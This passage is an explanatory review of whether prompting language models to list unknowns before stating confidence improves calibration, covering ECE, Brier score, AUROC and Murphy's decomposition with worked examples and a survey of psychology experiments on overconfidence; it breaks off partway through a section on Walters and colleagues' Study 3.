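# Does Prompting Models to List What They Do Not Know Improve Calibration?

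## Confidence, calibration and hedging

Language models can output a confidence figure with an answer, but the figure is often too high. A *listing prompt* is one attempt to fix this. It instructs the model to list unknowns, missing information or sources of uncertainty before stating its confidence, and it requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. The main question is whether the list makes the figure a better guide to which answers are right or only lowers it.

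The idea comes from psychology. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argued that people become overconfident partly because they overlook the evidence they don't have. They asked people to write down two pieces of missing information, or unknown factors, that would help them choose the right answer. For example, someone asked which of four cars has the largest engine could write "I don't know what a CX-5 is".

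In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) wrote a version of this prompt for models that predict events. Before giving a probability between 0% and 100%, the model has to list what key information is missing or unclear, which parts of its reasoning might be flawed, and what unexpected events could change the outcome.

Suppose a model's average confidence falls from 90% to 60% after it lists what it does not know. The list may have revealed real gaps behind the wrong answers, leading the model to lower its confidence in them. Or the request for doubts may have made the model sound more doubtful about everything. That would be *hedging*, meaning lower confidence or more cautious wording that does not depend on whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Several of the usual scores improve in both cases, so interpreting them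 requires knowing exactly what each one measures.

### Calibration and overconfidence

*Confidence* is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer being right. *Verbalized confidence* is confidence stated in numbers or words. In a model, it can differ from the probabilities computed internally as the model produces text. A listing prompt is meant to improve verbalized confidence.

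*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers at 70% confidence, 70% are right. It is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. *Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus the share of right answers, when the difference is positive. Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ answers,

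$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i .$$

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 90% confidence every time has an overconfidence of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. A negative result means the model is underconfident.

Averages can hide errors that cancel. A model that is 20 points too sure on half its answers and 20 points too unsure on the rest has an overconfidence of zero. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

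$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. Lower is better. Researchers often use ten or fifteen bins of equal width. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. They also report overconfidence separately, because ECE gives the size of a mismatch without its direction. In the example all 100 answers share a bin, so ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

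Suppose that with a listing prompt, Prompt A, the model gives the same 100 answers but states 60% confidence in every one. ECE drops from 0.30 to 0, a perfect score, but a user is no better able to tell which 40 answers to distrust. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the standard warning about ECE that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the error to zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

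### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2 .$$

A lower score is again better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. With 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the model's average score starts at 0.33.

In forecasting, the same formula usually uses the probability that an event will happen instead of confidence in a chosen answer. A forecast of 5% is then very confident, and hedging means moving towards 50%. Similarly, Walters and colleagues expected awareness of unknowns to move people's confidence towards 1/*n* on a multiple-choice question with *n* options, which is where someone with no knowledge would start.

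Statisticians prefer the Brier score to ECE because it is a *proper scoring rule*: the best expected score goes to whoever states the true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p) ,$$

which is smallest at $c = p$. ECE lacks this property. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, illustrate the difference with simulated answers, half of them right on average. A predictor that always says 50% gets a perfect ECE of 0, but a Brier score of 0.25, well short of perfect.

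Hedging can still improve the Brier score, even though the score is proper. Under Prompt A, each right answer scores 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The average has improved from 0.33, by more than a quarter, although the model still gives every answer the same confidence. Properness guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. A model that starts far from those probabilities can improve a lot by a method as crude as lowering its confidence on every answer.

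### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists have long distinguished a closely related quantity, *resolution*, from calibration. Koriat notes in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* that calibration can be perfect when resolution is very low, and vice versa.

Suppose a different listing prompt, Prompt B, leaves the answers the same, but after writing its list the model gives 80% confidence to 60 of them, of which 48 are right, and 30% to the other 40, of which 12 are right. As under Prompt A, ECE is 0, because both groups are perfectly calibrated, and mean confidence is 60%. But a user can now use the confidence figures, for example by first checking the 40 doubtful answers, which contain 28 of the 40 errors.

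The usual measure of this is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name from signal detection.) With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs where the right answer has higher confidence}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{\text{ties}\}}{R \times W} .$$

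An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a win, and ties are common because models often repeat a few round numbers. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, so read literally it would give a model that always says 90% an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5.

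For Prompt B, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 48 × 28 = 1,344 of them, the right answer is at 80% and the wrong one at 30%. Another 912 are ties, with 48 × 12 at 80% and 12 × 28 at 30%. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. Before any listing prompt, and under Prompt A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50.

The same contrast appears in which answers lose confidence. Prompt A lowers confidence by 30 points on right and wrong answers alike, which is a *uniform shift*. Prompt B produces a *selective shift*, in which confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones. Mean confidence drops from 90% to 70% on right answers and from 90% to 45% on wrong ones. The average fall is 30 points under both prompts, so the two shifts look the same in a table that gives only mean confidence before and after.

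A selective shift in confidence can come from topic difficulty alone. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are on an easy topic, where the model gets 45 right, and 50 are on a hard one, where it gets 15 right. If a list leads the model to lower its confidence only on the hard-topic answers, and by the same amount on each, AUROC rises to 0.81 because most of those answers are wrong. Within each topic, right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a predictor that used only the difficulty of each question, and not the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83. Knowing which topics are hard is useful, but it doesn't help a user who asks only about the hard topic pick out the errors.

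### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and there is an exact way to take it apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided it into three terms, with weather forecasts in mind. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that $n_k$ answers have confidence $c_k$ and a share $a_k$ of them are right. Let $\bar{a}$ be the share of right answers overall. Then

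$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Calibration error, which forecasters confusingly call "reliability", adds up the squared gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each group departs from the overall rate, and is subtracted from the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of answers that are right, so it stays at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 throughout the example because the answers never change.

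At the start, all the answers form a single group with a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 and no resolution, so the score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. Prompt A removes the calibration error but leaves resolution at zero, which lowers the score to 0.24. Prompt B also removes the calibration error, and it raises resolution to 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.06, so its score is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. The table also includes a cruder case, Prompt C, after which the model states 40% confidence for every answer.

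| | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% on all 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prompt A | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 80% on 60, 30% on 40 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Prompt C | 40% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 |

ECE measures only the calibration part of this split, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) point out in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They compare a model whose confidence clusters near its overall accuracy to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

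Resolution and AUROC usually move together, but they measure different things. AUROC uses only the order of the confidence figures, whereas resolution depends on how far apart the groups are in accuracy, regardless of which group has the higher confidence. If the two figures in Prompt B were swapped, so that the more accurate group got 30% and the less accurate group 80%, resolution would stay at 0.06 because the groups would still differ in accuracy by the same amount. AUROC would fall to 0.25, and the reversal would produce a large calibration error.

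Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the calibration term as the drop in the Brier score when each stated confidence is replaced with the actual accuracy of the answers given at that confidence. In the example, this means replacing every 90% with 60%, as Prompt A did. Anyone with a record of the model's past answers could have made the same correction without asking the model to list anything.

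Recalibration does not improve discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Similarly, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that AUROC stays the same under any monotonic transformation, meaning one that preserves the order of the figures. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 60, no formula applied to those figures can show which answers are wrong.

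This can make a useful prompt look worse than a useless one. Suppose the list had sorted the answers exactly as in Prompt B, but the model had stated 95% and 80% instead of 80% and 30%. AUROC would still be 0.75, but the Brier score would be about 0.29, worse than Prompt A and slightly worse than Prompt C. Simply correcting the two stated figures would lower the Brier score to 0.18, which neither Prompt A nor Prompt C can reach.

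### Where lower confidence helps and where it does harm

Prompt C overshoots. It turns a model that was 30 points overconfident into one that is 20 points underconfident, and its Brier score still beats the starting point, 0.28 against 0.33. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let $d$ be overconfidence and subtract the same amount $s$ from the confidence in every answer. Expanding the square gives

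$$\text{Brier}_{\text{new}} = \text{Brier}_{\text{old}} - 2sd + s^2 .$$

The score improves whenever $s$ is between zero and $2d$, and improves most at $s = d$. For example, a model that is 30 points overconfident gains from any blanket cut smaller than 60 points. The formula holds whatever the model's discrimination, provided no confidence figure hits zero. A prompt writer who knew nothing about the questions could therefore improve the score just by making the model sound less sure, and a wide range of cuts would work.

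If $d$ is zero, the same cut can only worsen the Brier score, and if $d$ is negative it does more harm. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 right on an easier test and again states 90% throughout. Its Brier score is 0.05, and the 30-point cut that looked so good under Prompt A raises it to 0.17. Walters and colleagues raised this concern about their own method, since a general reduction in confidence would make well-calibrated people underconfident and underconfident people more so.

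Whether a hedging prompt seems to improve calibration depends heavily on the questions in the test. People are usually overconfident on hard questions, and Michael and colleagues found the same in language models, along with underconfidence on easy ones. Researchers tend to pick hard questions because they learn little from a test on which a model gets everything right. On hard questions, almost anything that lowers a model's confidence will seem to improve its calibration.

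The selection can even create the overconfidence. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, describes someone who is perfectly calibrated on a set of claims but is tested only on the false ones. None of the claims they hold with 80% confidence will be true, although their reasoning was sound. Dorst is arguing against inferring irrationality from poor calibration, but the same selection can just as easily make a hedging prompt look effective.

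Changes in accuracy also complicate the comparison. Writing a list may lead a model to change its answers. If it then gets 70% right instead of 60%, its overconfidence falls by 10 percentage points even if its confidence stays the same. The uncertainty term in Murphy's split also falls, from 0.24 to 0.21. The answers have improved, but these changes don't show whether the model has become better at judging them.

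People who write listing prompts for everyday use know about some of these risks. Product on Purpose's *Consider the Unknowns*, a set of instructions for AI agents modelled on the work of Walters and colleagues, has the agent list what it doesn't know, rate how much each item matters, and then restate its confidence. It treats unchanged confidence as a valid result, warns against using the method on a judge who is already calibrated or underconfident, and notes that its evidence comes from people, not AI agents. The warning is sound but hard to follow. To know whether a model is overconfident on a certain kind of question, a user needs a record of how it did on similar questions. With that record, the user could correct the average error directly, without a list.

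## People asked for reasons against their answers

Psychologists were asking people to argue against their own answers long before Walters and colleagues asked for unknowns. Reasons against an answer are evidence a person already has, while unknowns are evidence the person lacks. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran the classic experiments, reported in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). They suspected that people become overconfident because they rely on the evidence for their chosen answer and neglect the evidence against it. If so, having to write down both should improve calibration, even without feedback.

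### Reasons for and against both answers

In Experiment 1, 73 paid volunteers answered two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, they chose an answer and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. For ten more, they also had to list reasons for and against each answer in a two-by-two table before choosing, and rate the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. Almost anything counted as a reason, including vague memories and gut feelings. The task took about three minutes a question. Five people left out confidence figures or misused the scale, so the analysis covers 68 people and 680 answers in each condition.

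| Experiment 1 | Plain questions | With reasons | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% | No |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% | Yes |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.1 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 | Yes |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 | No |

On the plain questions, people's Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. With the table of reasons, their calibration was among the best Koriat and colleagues had observed.

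Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, 4.0 from higher accuracy and 2.3 from lower confidence. Accuracy may have risen because writing out the evidence helped people notice mistakes. But the rise was not statistically significant, and if it was due to chance, writing reasons reduced overconfidence by only about a quarter.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score gives a similar result. The score improved by 0.037, and lower calibration error accounts for 0.017 of that, less than half. The rest comes from higher accuracy and higher resolution. Perfect recalibration of the plain answers would have brought their score to 0.246 − 0.022 = 0.224. With reasons, people scored 0.209, which is better still, but that advantage depends entirely on the gains in accuracy and resolution, which were not significant.

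People gave 50% as their confidence more often and 100% less often, and used the figures in between about as much as before, so they did not simply lower every answer by the same amount. Average overconfidence accounted for 0.091², or about 0.008, of the original calibration error, and a uniform cut could have removed no more than that. Giving reasons removed twice as much. But people could have achieved this by becoming warier of extreme figures, without getting any better at spotting their errors. Resolution doubled, which is promising, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

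### One reason for or against the chosen answer

Everyone in Experiment 1 answered the plain questions first, so practice might explain the improvement. The extra effort of writing reasons might explain it too. Experiment 2 tested both possibilities, as well as which kind of reasons mattered. Its 200 new volunteers answered 30 plain questions, then 30 more that also asked for reasons. This time they chose an answer before writing their reasons, and then gave their confidence. 66 volunteers wrote the best reason they could think of supporting their choice, 66 wrote the best reason contradicting it, and 68 wrote one of each.

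| Reason requested | People analysed | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| Both | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The only significant change was the fall in calibration error among people who wrote a contradicting reason. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. That result counts against practice or effort as the cause of the improvement, since the supporting group had the same practice and also wrote a reason for every question.

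The evidence for a difference between the other two groups is weaker. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both, and mean confidence dropped by less than a point in each. The fall in calibration error was significant in only one group, which isn't good evidence that the two instructions work differently. Koriat and colleagues gave no Brier score or resolution for Experiment 2, so its effect on discrimination is unknown.

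The researchers had expected the request for both reasons to work. It may have failed because the contradicting reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting ones. The order of the steps may also have mattered, since people in Experiment 1 had written their reasons before choosing. To test this, a further 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, but their calibration did not improve either. Some of them may have privately settled on an answer before writing anything, which no instruction can prevent.

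People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 people asked for a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, though the improvement in calibration stayed significant with them included. Some of the remaining 55 also occasionally wrote a supporting reason by mistake.

### Whether the reasons affected confidence

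Koriat and colleagues divided the task into two stages. People first search their memory until they choose an answer, then review the evidence and decide how confident to be. They favour reasons for an answer over reasons against it during the search, and disregard evidence that contradicts their choice during the review.

The results of Experiment 1 fit this account. Across ten questions, the average person wrote 18.3 reasons for an answer and 13.4 against one. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and 0.39 with the strength of the first reason against the rejected answer. For the reasons that contradicted the choice, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.02. People who wrote a strong objection to their answer were about as confident as those who wrote a weak one.

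Koriat and colleagues suggested how writing contradicting reasons could improve calibration even if people ignore those reasons when judging their confidence. Having to produce the reasons may lower confidence in general, while supporting evidence still determines which answers get more confidence. That would be close to a uniform shift, and the content of the list would matter little.

The correlations are not conclusive, though. They pool 620 answers from 62 people, and differences between people could hide a link that exists within each person's answers. Koriat and colleagues also did not check whether strong objections were more common when the answer was wrong, and if they were not, people were right to ignore them.

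### A hint to be less sure

A request for objections may also work as a hint. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, two of the three researchers, took up this possibility with MacGregor in *Categorical Confidence* (1983). They wrote that the few methods that had reduced overconfidence seemed to be "directive in character" rather than to improve people's sense of how much they know.

Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a project at Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's research group, raises the worry that people repeatedly told to think of why they might be wrong could take this as a message to state lower figures, whatever they privately feel. But people in earlier studies had ignored both warnings about other people's overconfidence and explicit permission to answer 50% whenever they were guessing.

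Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein wanted to prompt people to think of contrary evidence without hinting that they should doubt themselves. They gave some people questions with one proposed answer and others the same questions with a second possible answer added. Adding the second answer reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. But in the same study, people who had to give reasons for and against their answers did no better than those who didn't. The results support the theory that people neglect contrary evidence, but they are evidence against listing reasons as a remedy.

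The project also showed that people can lower their confidence without judging their answers any better. Eight academic experts on confidence answered 500 general-knowledge questions. They all knew the research on overconfidence, and their average confidence was slightly below their accuracy, so they had overcorrected for the usual bias. But their accuracy rose no more steeply with their confidence than untrained people's did. Perceptronics called the lower confidence a technical correction, and thought that a steeper rise would require a change in how people think.

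Research on other biases gives better evidence that the technique does more than hint. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite possibility, or giving them materials that made it more noticeable, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, even though that last instruction put more pressure on them to look unbiased. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against a suggested number weakened anchoring, the pull of such a number on people's estimates, even among experts. Neither result is about calibration, and a less biased judgement can still come with a badly chosen confidence figure.

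### Lawyers predicting their own cases

The largest test outside the laboratory found no benefit. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) followed 481 American lawyers, each with a case due for trial within six to twelve months. The lawyers named the minimum outcome they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. Some of them, chosen at random, first had to give reasons why they might fall short.

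The 212 lawyers asked for reasons and the 269 who weren't had the same mean confidence, 64.3%. Overall, 56.8% of the lawyers reached their goal, and both groups were clearly overconfident when they gave figures above 60%. The groups differed only among lawyers who put their chances below 45%, where those asked for reasons were well calibrated and the others were underconfident. This difference may well be chance, since the comparison involves only 65 people and the difference doesn't appear anywhere else on the scale.

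Eighteen of the 212 lawyers resisted the exercise and gave no reason, but Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues kept them in the reasons group. The others' reasons were mostly about the facts of the case, the judge or the jury. Only 3.2% of the first reasons were about the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the lawyers started from the outcome they wanted and adjusted too little, and that people with a personal stake in a case and some control over it are harder to correct. They point out that in earlier studies where thinking about the weaknesses of one's case reduced bias, the researchers had assigned people to simulated cases. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the stakes. They also cite two other cases in which similar methods failed, one using arguments against a chosen answer and the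 other using pessimistic scenarios about personal plans.

The result does count against the idea that asking for objections automatically makes people hedge. The lawyers did not lower their confidence at all.

### A rival explanation of overconfidence

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, note that other researchers had trouble replicating the original result, and propose a different cause of overconfidence. On their account, people quickly sense which answer is more familiar, tentatively assume it is true, and search their memory for an explanation. They give the other answer little thought, so they lack a case for it, and listing objections to the answer they favour may not supply one.

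Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students 30 questions about personal finance. In the standard procedure, students chose one of two answers and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. In the alternative, they rated each answer separately from 0% to 100%, as though it were the only one. The researchers then divided the rating of the chosen answer by the sum of the two ratings. A student who gave 90% to the chosen answer and 40% to the other would get a confidence of 90/130, or 69%.

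Separate ratings lowered both confidence and overconfidence, and confidence varied more with how plausible the wrong answer was. In a second experiment with 141 students, one group also had to type an explanation of why each answer was true before rating it. That group was even less overconfident, and on half the questions it was underconfident.

These results support the idea that people neglect the rival answer, but they are less clear evidence of better judgement. The division itself may account for part of the fall, since a student who says 90% and 40% hasn't become less sure of the first answer. A plausible wrong answer also makes a question harder, so responding to its plausibility could be like knowing which topics are hard.

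Some psychologists doubt that neglected evidence is needed to explain overconfidence. One explanation is that researchers choose unusually tricky questions. Another is that people may have a well-calibrated sense of how likely they are to be right but make random errors when they turn it into a number. The answers with the highest numbers will then tend to be those that the errors pushed upwards, so fewer of them will be right than the numbers imply. If this fully explained overconfidence, there would be no missing evidence for a list of reasons to restore. Sieck and colleagues object that such models give little guidance in advance about why separate ratings should reduce overconfidence.

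### When objections are hard to find

A longer list of objections can even make people more confident. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, showed this for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. Their participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most learned who had won, and some of these then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed to them if they hadn't known it.

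| Condition | Mean probability of the actual result |
|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48.3% |
| Told, no list | 58.2% |
| Told, asked for two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Told, asked for ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Students asked for ten alternatives listed almost nine on average, so they had far more counterarguments to consider than those asked for two. They also found the task much harder, and the harder they found it, the more likely they thought the actual result had been. Sanna and colleagues concluded that people take difficulty in imagining other outcomes as a sign that there weren't many ways for them to happen. Asking for two alternatives didn't backfire in this way, but it didn't significantly reduce the bias either.

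*Debiasing the hindsight bias* used a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, and found that asking people to list 12 alternatives backfired in the same way. The effect disappeared when people blamed their difficulty in finding alternatives on their own lack of knowledge, so it apparently depended on how they interpreted that difficulty.

These experiments did not measure calibration, and their participants had no answers that could be right or wrong. But the same inference could affect people who have to argue against their own answers. Sieck and colleagues suggest that a fruitless search for objections may raise confidence in the favoured answer, which could explain why lists of reasons often fail. This rise in confidence need not be a mistake. If objections really are harder to find when an answer is right, then difficulty finding one is useful evidence. But asking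 for ten objections makes the search hard whatever the answer, so the difficulty is no longer informative.

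## People asked to list what they do not know

Someone who can't think of an objection to their answer can usually name something they don't know about the question. Walters and colleagues asked people to list these gaps. An objection counts against the chosen answer, but a missing fact could support it or count against it. On the question about car engines, for example, it would help to know whether a Mitsubishi Lancer is a sedan or an SUV. Not knowing this means there is less evidence for whichever car you picked, but it doesn't make the Lancer a better or worse answer.

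### Neglected unknowns as a cause of overconfidence

Walters and colleagues define unknown evidence as a variable whose value a person doesn't know, but which should change their confidence if they learned it. In their theory, people base their confidence partly on how much of this evidence they notice is missing. The more they notice, the closer their confidence moves to the guessing rate of 1/*n*. Most people notice too little, so their confidence stays too high. This can happen even if they weigh the evidence they have without bias. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had instead attributed overconfidence to people neglecting known evidence against their answer.

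The theory comes without a formula, but a weighted average captures the idea. If $c$ is a person's confidence before considering unknowns and $w$ is the weight they give to what is missing, their new confidence is

$$c_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,c + \frac{w}{n} .$$

With two options and $w = 0.2$, confidence of 90% falls to 82% and confidence of 60% falls to 58%. If $w$ is the same for every answer, recalibration could produce the same effect as the list. If people were already surer of their right answers, their confidence would fall more on those than on wrong ones. For the list to improve discrimination, people have to give more weight to unknowns when their answer is wrong.

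There is good evidence that people neglect missing information. Walters and colleagues cite studies in which people overlooked unlisted reasons why a car might not start, underestimated unexpected delays, and ignored unmentioned product features. But they also cite Fox and Clemen's finding that people's probabilities were closer to 1/*n* for events they knew less about, so people do respond to their own ignorance to some extent.

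Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against, and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. They rated their information as adequate as the control group rated its own, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a scale from 0 to 100). When some of them read the missing arguments, their average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

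This fits the theory, but hearing only one side could raise confidence even in someone who knows there is another side. The question also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone was overconfident. Gehlbach and colleagues propose that people list their open questions before making a judgement, but they did not test this.

### Unknowns that people mention on their own

In Study 1, Walters and colleagues gave 134 students ten two-choice questions and asked for their confidence, between 50% and 100%. On three of the questions, the students also typed their reasons for being more or less confident. Nobody told them to think about unknowns, but one student, asked whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce was president first, wrote that they didn't know much about Jackson. The students later rated how far each reason was about something unknown to them, from 1 (completely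 known) to 7 (completely unknown). The scale runs the other way in the appendix's sample instructions, so the researchers presumably reversed the ratings before analysing them.

The students were 5.2 points overconfident on these three questions. Each extra point on the scale of unknowns was associated with 3.1 points less confidence and 3.8 points less overconfidence. Two coders also rated how strongly each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. Their ratings explained only 2% of the differences in confidence between students, and adding the ratings of unknowns raised this to 15%.

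All of this is correlational. As Walters and colleagues acknowledge, people who already feel unsure may be more likely to mention unknowns.

In a question-by-question analysis, students were less confident but more often right where they mentioned more unknowns, so the unknowns did not point to errors. Each extra point on the scale for unknowns went with 3.7 points less confidence and 3.3 points more accuracy. This pattern reduces overconfidence, but it makes confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong. The researchers had not predicted this, and with only three questions it may come from a quirk of one of them, such as seeming obscure when most people get it right.

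### Listing unknowns before stating confidence

In Study 2, Walters and colleagues gave 254 people from a university subject pool eight general-knowledge questions with four options each, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group only answered the questions and stated their confidence. Another had to write down "two pieces of missing information or two unknown factors" that would help them find the right answer. The third group, asked to consider the alternative, wrote two reasons for an option they had rejected, much as in the experiments by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

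People often listed broad unknowns. Asked which of four countries has the highest life expectancy, one person wondered about economic conditions in Greece. Asked which film had earned the most, another said they didn't know how popular cinemas were when the films came out.

| Study 2 | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
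| Alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |

People who listed unknowns were still far too confident, but they were 8.0 points less overconfident than people who listed nothing, a significant difference. Only 4.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 3.7 came from higher accuracy, which the theory doesn't predict, since naming a gap gives no reason to switch answers. The difference in accuracy was not significant and may well be chance. If so, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by only about half of the 8.0 points.

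Considering the alternative, by contrast, left confidence unchanged but significantly raised accuracy, presumably because some people saw that an option they had rejected was better supported and switched to it. This reduced overconfidence, but the reduction was just short of statistical significance.

Two participants, drawn at random, could win up to $212, depending on how many questions they got right and on their Brier score. This gave everyone a reason to state their confidence honestly. But Walters and colleagues do not report Brier scores for the three groups, so the published results don't show whether the unknowns group had better scores.

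### Randomly drawn questions and a block without a list

The overconfidence in Study 2 may have arisen because the questions were hard. For Study 3, Walters and colleagues randomly drew 45 two-choice questions on nine topics from a pool of 778,169, and gave each person 20 of them at random. They analysed answers from 250 people in an online panel. Each person answered ten questions without making a list, then ten more for which they listed either what they did not know or reasons for the other answer.

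| Study 3 | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | 5.5 → 0.8 |
| Alternative | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | 4.5 → 3.4 |

The result is much clearer here because accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop in overconfidence came from lower confidence. People who listed unknowns ended up almost perfectly calibrated on average. But they would have produced the same averages if they had ignored their lists and lowered every confidence estimate by five points.

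The block without a list always came first, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People may have become more cautious as they worked through the questions, or reacted to getting any new instruction. No group answered both blocks without a list, so the experiment can't measure how much confidence would have fallen anyway. The people who considered the alternative provide a partial check, since they had the same practice and also had to write something. Their confidence fell by 2.0 points, compared with 5.0 for people who listed unknowns. Practice and writing can't easily explain the 3.0-point difference, which was significant.

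Overconfidence fell by 4.7 points when people listed unknowns and by 1.1 points when they considered the alternative, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .16). The two groups' overconfidence did not differ significantly in Study 2 either. In their abstract, Walters and colleagues call listing unknowns "more effective" than considering the alternative. Their data support this for lowering confidence, but not for reducing overconfidence, which is the goal.

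### Whether the fall in confidence was selective

In Study 3, Walters and colleagues also checked whether confidence fell only where it had been too high. People were overconfident on four of the nine topics: which president was elected first, the calories in foods, the calories in drinks, and atomic weights. They were well calibrated or underconfident on the other five: life expectancy, distance from Kansas City, state populations, box office revenue, and the fuel economy of cars.

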